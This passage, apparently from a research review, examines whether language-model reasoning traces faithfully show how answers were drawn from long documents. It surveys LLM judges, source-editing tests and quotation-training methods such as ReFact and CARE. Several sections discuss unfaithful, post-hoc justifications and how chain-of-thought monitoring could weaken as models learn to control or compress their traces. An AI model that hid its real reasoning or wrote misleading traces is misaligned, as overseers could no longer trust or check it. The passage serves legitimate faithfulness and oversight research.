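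The judge of step errors is closer to a grounding judge than the other one is, and its average was lower than the other's for all four models. This is consistent with the view that an error in a step differs from a misleading account of how the model reached its answer. A developer who wants to detect both problems will probably need separate scores.

The results probably overstate what judges can detect. The annotators and the judges both looked for visible signs in the trace, so both would accept a smooth, fully grounded trace that the model wrote to justify an answer it already had. The methods that changed the trace and checked whether the answer changed scored lower against the annotators' labels, but those labels can't show which method better detects what happened inside the model.

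Li, Yang and colleagues compared the judgments of three LLMs that saw only the trace with measurements taken inside the model. The judges agreed closely with one another, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they labelled 82% of the cases as premature convergence, a pattern that made up only 1.4% of mismatches by the internal measurements. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they have identified what the model was doing.

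### Traces as partial evidence

Defenders of traces reply that leaving something out doesn't make the rest false. A model that uses the hint "I think it's 23 years" could still correctly quote both bridge dates and subtract them. Its trace would be incomplete, but the reader could rely on every step. The answer could also have had two causes, with the hint suggesting it and the subtraction confirming it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) defend this position, writing in their title that chain-of-thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". Li, Shi and Li describe that work as treating a trace as a lossy account of the computation, one that leaves out detail.

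The reply works well for right answers with sound steps. It works less well for the false justifications in Anthropic's training experiment, which misled by what they included. But a step check can find errors of that kind. If a hint leads a model to an answer that conflicts with the source, grounded steps cannot validly lead to that answer unless the source contradicts itself or the trace leaves something out.

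Omitted evidence is a more serious problem for documents. If clause 14 sets a notice period of 30 days and an amendment on page 212 changes it to 45, a model predisposed to answer 30 could quote clause 14 accurately and stop there. A judge that checks only the written steps would miss the omission, whether it came from that predisposition or from a failure to find the amendment.

#### Usefulness without completeness

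Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, defend reading traces for a different purpose, detecting an intention to misbehave. They accept that this will miss some misbehaviour and recommend it alongside other safety methods. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitoring traces works better than monitoring actions alone, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. It also reports that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, because a long trace can omit one hint and still contain plenty of other evidence about what the model will do.

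An admission in a trace is stronger evidence than silence. If a model writes "I can't find the clause, so I'll assume 30 days," the reader has good reason to think that the figure didn't come from the contract. If the trace contains no such admission, the reader has learned less. Suppose a model answers from expectation 20% of the time, admits it in 70% of those cases, and never admits it falsely. Among traces with no admission, the share that rest on expectation is

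(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) = 7%

With an admission rate of 25%, the share is 16%. The reader started at 20%, so the absence of an admission is only slightly reassuring. These admission rates are close to Young's average and Anthropic's figure for Claude, but nobody has measured the equivalent rate for models that answer document questions from memory.

#### How informative traces may become

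Traces may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace. The paper calls both measures imperfect but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. A model that can combine facts from a contract without writing anything down has less need for its written steps, so those steps may reveal less about how it found the answer.

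Training could counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, December 2026) describes a reward for traces that are informative about the model's own output, based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Training with this reward improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less monitorable, including one trained to compress its reasoning and one trained against a monitor. In other models, it also made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

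This is promising for predicting what a model will do, but it is less direct evidence about whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer. A trace written to justify an answer the model had already settled on can also be highly informative about that answer. For example, "Clause 14 sets 30 days" predicts the answer "30 days" equally well whether the model took the figure from the clause or from memory.

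### Tests that bear on document tasks

Three kinds of intervention can show how a model uses a document. Each involves running the model again, which a judge that only reads the finished trace doesn't do.

| Intervention | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change a fact in the source and have the model reason again | If the answer changes to match, it depended on the source | Whether the answer depended on the written steps |
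| Remove the source and ask again | If the model can no longer answer, memory wasn't enough | If it still can, whether it used memory when it had the source |
| Edit a step in the trace and ask for the answer | If the answer changes to match, it depended on that step | If it doesn't change, whether the model ignored the step or corrected it from the source |

Changing the source is the best test for the lawyer's problem. She could change 30 days to 45 in a copy of the contract and ask the question again. If the model answers "45 days", it can follow the contract even when the text conflicts with what it learned in training, at least for this question. She could also add a wrong guess to her question to see whether the model repeats it, which would be closer to her work than a hint in a multiple-choice exam.

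Changing the source before the model reasons tests whether the model uses the document at all, while changing it afterwards, as in the crossed-evidence experiment, tests whether the final answer follows the document or the existing trace. A source could realistically change after the model has reasoned if a system retrieves an updated contract partway through a task. The results suggest that such a system should reason again from the new version.

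Long documents make these edits harder. Li, Shi and Li replaced every mention of an answer in just a few paragraphs, but they warn that a translation, a partial name or an unchanged fact could still reveal the original answer. A long contract may state the notice period in several places, and an edit that missed one would make the contract contradict itself. The test would then measure how the model resolves a contradiction, not whether it relies on the source.

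Unlike the redaction audit, these tests also require rerunning the model that wrote the trace, which can be expensive. For a 100,000-token source, testing ten facts one at a time takes about a million input tokens, and any repeat runs to account for chance variation in the answers would add more. A developer could probably afford this for a sample of important questions, but not for every trace a judge reads.

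## The case for training models to restate the source as they reason

LLM judges make many of their mistakes because they have to find the evidence for each step themselves. Some researchers therefore train the reasoning model to quote the source as it reasons. A lawyer checking a claim about a contract's notice period would then see the words of clause 14 next to the claim, and could find them in the contract with a text search.

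The timing of a quotation matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In the bridge trace, a model could mark its evidence for Birch's opening date in three ways:

- It writes "Birch opened in 1954" and afterwards adds the number of a source sentence that fits.
- It copies all the relevant sentences at a fixed point, such as an evidence section before the reasoning starts.
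- It quotes "The Birch bridge opened in 1954" only when it reaches a step that needs the date.

A citation added afterwards can't have influenced the step. A quotation that comes first could have, although it may not have.

### From sentence numbers to quotations

Early work used sentence numbers to cite the source. In *LONGCITE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens, then used each answer to search for supporting sentences and added their numbers. They trained two small models on 44,600 of these examples to write the answer and the numbers together. Training seems to matter, because asking GPT-4o to cite as it answered lowered its correctness score from 78.2 to 69.4, while the smaller of the two trained models scored 71.7 with citations and 67.6 without them. The numbers made the evidence easier to find, but Zhang and colleagues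 still used GPT-4o to judge whether the cited sentences supported each claim.

In *LONGFAITH*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) put passage numbers in the reasoning trace. They gave a model each question with its correct answer and the passages known to support it, and asked for step-by-step reasoning with citations. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 of these traces raised its exact-match score on MuSiQue from 19.0% to 40.6%. The citations seem to have contributed little to this gain, since similar traces without passage numbers gave 40.2%. On two other datasets, passage numbers added 1.6 and 3.6 points. Some of the overall gain may also come from a change in answer format, since in a related run the right answer appeared somewhere in the response 64.2% of the time before training and 62.8% after.

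Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) use the fixed-point design in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*. Their model must copy evidence word for word into one section before it starts reasoning in another. They argue that finding evidence is the main bottleneck, because evidence selected by a stronger model raised a Qwen3 model's MuSiQue score from about 45% to 63%. This gain probably overstates the importance of finding evidence, since the stronger model knew the right answer when it chose the evidence.

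In *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present CARE, a method that trains models to quote the source within their reasoning. They had one model write reasoning traces for HotpotQA questions and a second work the labelled supporting facts into them, with markers around each fact. They trained smaller models on 7,739 of these traces, then used reinforcement learning to reward the right answer, the right format and quotations that all appear in the source. CARE raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four sets of questions from 44.5 to 59.8. In an ablation on Qwen2.5 7B, the quotation reward added only about two points on average across five datasets.

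### How ReFact works

Jin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, try to teach a model to quote only what each step needs. Their method, published in July 2026, has four stages:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a question from HotpotQA or MuSiQue, the relevant passages and the labelled supporting facts. It writes a trace with numbered quotations, which can be as short as a name or as long as part of a paragraph.
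2. A filter keeps the trace only if it passes all four of the tests below.
3. The researchers insert the passages into unrelated novels or journal articles, which makes a source of 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens.
4. A small Qwen3 model learns to write the trace from the long source. It then practises by reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each question.

The same four tests supply the reward in the last stage:

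- **Format (weight 0.1):** The trace has the right structure, with matching markers around each quotation.
- **Accuracy (0.5):** The final answer is right.
- **Traceability (0.1):** Every quotation appears in the labelled supporting facts.
- **Answerability (0.3):** A separate model, GPT-4o, can work out the right answer from the quotations alone.

Traceability is stricter here than in CARE, which accepts any text that appears in the source, even if it is irrelevant. Answerability penalises omissions. If the bridge trace quoted Birch's opening date but not Alder's, GPT-4o could not calculate the 23-year gap. With each test scored 0 or 1, that trace would earn 0.7, and one that quoted both dates would earn 1.0.

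The instructions to Gemini require a quotation before every claim that the supporting facts can back, so the method is less selective than the phrase "only where needed" suggests. In practice, the steps without a quotation are mostly plans and deductions.

### Results at different lengths

On LongBench v1, ReFact raised Qwen3-4B's average F1 from 53.0 to 55.3 and cut its traces from 969 to 401 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, F1 rose from 56.0 to 58.4 and the traces shrank from 1,177 to 677 tokens. A judge has fewer chances to raise a false alarm when checking a shorter trace.

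CARE did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. It lowered Qwen3-4B's score slightly, to 52.3, and raised Qwen3-8B's by only 0.2. This may be because Qwen3 models already reason before they answer, so they had less to learn from CARE than older models did.

Most of LongBench v1 is below the 16,000-token threshold for long context. Zhang and colleagues put its average English document at about 7,000 words. LV-Eval is a better test because its sources run from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table gives average F1 at each length, weighting the four task groups equally.

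| Model and training | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 46.1 | 38.8 | 35.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, CARE | 45.2 | 39.0 | 34.3 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReFact | 48.8 | 46.4 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 50.2 | 49.8 | 42.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, CARE | 55.0 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReFact | 57.2 | 52.7 | 48.0 | 38.4 |

ReFact improved both models at every length, but it did not slow their decline as sources got longer. Between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B lost about 15 points without the training and 16 with it, while Qwen3-8B lost 15 and 19. This is a little disappointing, since the training included sources of up to 128,000 tokens.

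On LongBench v2, which has more realistic documents, accuracy didn't improve. Qwen3-4B went from 27.7% to 27.6% and Qwen3-8B from 35.9% to 35.4%. Qwen3-4B's result is not very informative, because guessing scores 25%. Both models produced much shorter output, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 3,045 tokens to 944.

The individual rewards had small effects. After the first training stage, Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 on LongBench v1. Reinforcement learning for format and accuracy raised the score to 54.8, adding traceability lowered it to 54.4, and adding answerability raised it to 55.3. The larger model followed the same pattern, and traceability lowered its score by a full point. Rewarding quotations merely for being real doesn't seem to improve answer scores much.

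These scores don't measure grounding. Jin and colleagues also compared the quotations with the labelled supporting facts, and ReFact's overlapped more with them than CARE's did (an F1 of 45.2 against 44.0 for Qwen3-4B, and 51.0 against 45.1 for Qwen3-8B). ReFact's traces quoted seven to nine facts each, while CARE's quoted 25 to 32. GPT-5.4 also rated ReFact's traces highest for qualities such as factuality and coherence. But its instructions favoured the style ReFact teaches by describing ideal reasoning as "minimal and sufficient" and telling it to mark down irrelevant facts even if the source contained them. GPT-5.4 was also given the correct answers, and no person labelled the individual steps.

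### What a text search can check

A program can verify an exact quotation by searching the source for it, as Zhu and colleagues did when choosing their training data. Unlike a judge's verdict, the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the trace is.

The search also locates each quotation in the source, so a judge could read only the text around it. If each of 30 steps has a quotation and the judge reads 500 tokens around each one, it reads about 15,000 tokens of source in total. Reading all of a 100,000-token source at every step would take 3 million. The judge also doesn't need a similarity search to find the passages.

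A real quotation can fail to support the inference drawn from it. One of Jin and colleagues' examples asks which body of water is near the birthplace of George Mills, a footballer born in Deptford. The trained model quoted two facts about Deptford, that it is on the south bank of the Thames and that the River Ravensbourne divides it from Greenwich. It gave the expected answer, "River Thames", on the grounds that the Thames was the more prominent river. Neither quotation supports that comparison. The untrained model found much the same evidence but chose Deptford Creek. A text search would confirm every quotation in the trace but not whether the choice was sound.

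Selective quotation causes a similar problem. Suppose clause 14 reads "Either party may end this contract on 30 days' notice after the first year," and the trace stops quoting at "notice". The quoted words match the source, but the lawyer would wrongly think that either party can end the contract during the first year. Very short quotations are also weak evidence. ReFact allows a quotation to be a single name or phrase, and "1954" would match any mention of that year. Searching for quoted words also can't reveal that the model overlooked the amendment on page 212.

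Quotations may also make readers too trusting. *HoT* (2025), which studies reasoning with highlighted facts, raises the concern that highlights could lead users to accept wrong answers. It tests a possible remedy in which an LLM judge rates its confidence in each highlight. The judge gave low ratings to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. But 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers still got a high rating, so the ratings would give readers little warning.

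### Training without labelled facts

ReFact needs labelled supporting facts both to write its example traces and to score traceability. HotpotQA and MuSiQue include these labels, but a law firm's contracts don't, and someone would have to read each contract with each question in mind to add them.

The need for labels limits training more than use, since the finished model can answer questions without them. Qwen3-4B's score on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, rose from 40.7 to 43.5, although all the training questions came from Wikipedia-based datasets. The LongBench v2 results suggest that similar gains may not appear on every benchmark.

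Some methods need fewer labels. CARE uses them only in its first stage. Its reinforcement learning needs only questions and answers, because a program can check whether a quotation is in the source without knowing which facts matter. However, this reward is the same whether or not the quotation is useful. *LongR* (2026) alternates reasoning with extracts from the source and adds a reward based on information gain, a measure of how much new text reduces uncertainty.

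Guan and colleagues instead use a reward model to rate the copied evidence from 1 to 5. This raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eight benchmarks to 63.1, compared with 59.2 for rewarding answers alone, but the method again depends on an unreliable judge. The reward model picked the best of six sets of evidence 69% of the time at the start of training and 74% later. Its own further training is also somewhat circular, because it used only cases in which high ratings went with right answers and low ratings with wrong ones. This could teach the reward model to recognise right answers instead of good evidence. The step reward in GRACE depended on a model in much the same way.

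Three annotators read 100 examples that both trained models had answered correctly, without knowing which model had written them. They judged that the copied evidence was enough to support the answer in 97.3% of cases for the model trained with the evidence reward and 92.6% for the model trained without it. This suggests that requiring an evidence section is enough to get sufficient evidence most of the time, even without the reward. But the annotators judged the evidence against the final answer and didn't assess the reasoning in between, and the sample excluded every question that either model got wrong.

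GPT-4o has an easier task in ReFact than most judges do, because it is given only a few quotations. On Wikipedia questions, however, it might be able to answer from its training data and so pass a set of quotations that isn't sufficient. Testing it on the same questions without any quotations would show how often this could happen.

### Whether the model relies on what it quotes

A model could learn to quote the source but still answer from memory. Tests on ConFiQA, whose passages contradict well-known facts, provide some evidence against this. The table shows averages across ConFiQA's three question types.

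| Model and training | Answer matches the source | Answer follows memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 54.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, CARE | 62.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ReFact | 64.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 52.8% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, CARE | 64.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReFact | 63.9% | 14.3% |

Both methods made the models follow the source more often, so the training changed more than how the traces look. ReFact's advantage over CARE is small here, and its models still gave the remembered answer 13% to 14% of the time.

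It is less clear that the quotations caused the improvement. Both methods also train a model to answer from a supplied source, and that alone could explain it. CARE's ablation tested Qwen2.5 7B on CofCA, a set of questions about altered Wikipedia text. The model scored 58.4 before training, 57.3 after training without the quotation reward, and 60.6 after training with it. So the quotation reward probably helped, but only by about three points.

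Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, report much larger gains from training models to copy heavily from the source. With only 365 training examples, their version of Llama 3 8B answered 92.8% of questions correctly on FaithEval, another test with altered facts, compared with 80.2% for the best alternative. They also compared the model's likely next words with and without the source throughout its reasoning, and the results suggest that training mainly lowered the model's confidence in what it had memorized. But where a correct answer was available, they had added it to the best copied response in the training data and added wrong answers to other copied responses. The model may therefore have learned to prefer the source's answer independently of learning to copy.

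A model could get a perfect score on a conflict test by reading the altered fact in the source, settling on its answer, and only then quoting the sentence, in which case the quotation had no effect on the answer. Ruling this out would require changing the quotation in the trace while leaving the source alone, and Jin and colleagues report no such test. Guan and colleagues have some indirect evidence that what a model copies influences what it writes next. When they held the evidence section fixed and sampled the reasoning repeatedly, the attempts were essentially the same for 96.5% of questions, compared with 76.0% when the evidence varied.

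The facts a model states can be only loosely connected to its conclusion. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The two traces had a similarity of 0.78, close to the 0.82 for pairs with the same answer and far above the 0.14 average for traces about unrelated questions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki in both traces as an astronomer, comet discoverer and guitar teacher. In one trace it then accepted a document's false claim that he was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim. High similarity doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant, because the score can miss a single decisive sentence, but it does mean that a list of accurate facts may reveal little about why the model answered as it did.

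A model can also cite a passage for its wording instead of its content. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, took four words from a model's answer, added them to a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, a model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. On three sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage. Three models trained further with rewards that didn't cover citations were no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge the objection that the altered passage did contain the words, so citing it could count as following instructions.

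*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that a model's inputs and outputs alone can't show whether it used the document it cites. That seems too pessimistic, given what controlled changes like this one can reveal. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test in training, penalizing the model whenever its citation moves to the altered passage. The penalty would need neither labels nor a judge, but they haven't tried it.

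*SelfCite* (2025) describes a more developed reward of this kind, for citations in answers. Let *C* be the source, *E* the cited sentences and *r* the statement they support. Necessity is how far the model's log probability of writing *r* falls when *E* is removed, and sufficiency is how well it holds up when only *E* remains:

necessity = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

sufficiency = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

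The reward is their sum, log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*). Suppose the model would write "Birch opened in 1954" with a probability of 0.7 from the cited sentence alone and 0.1 from the source without it. Using natural logarithms, the reward is log(0.7/0.1), or 1.95. If the model had memorized the date in training and would write it with a probability of 0.6 without the cited sentence, the reward would be only 0.15.

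This reward, unlike a text search, depends on whether the sentence affects what the model writes. Like NSF-CoT, though, it handles repeated facts poorly, so in a long contract, a citation to a clause the model did use could earn almost no reward.
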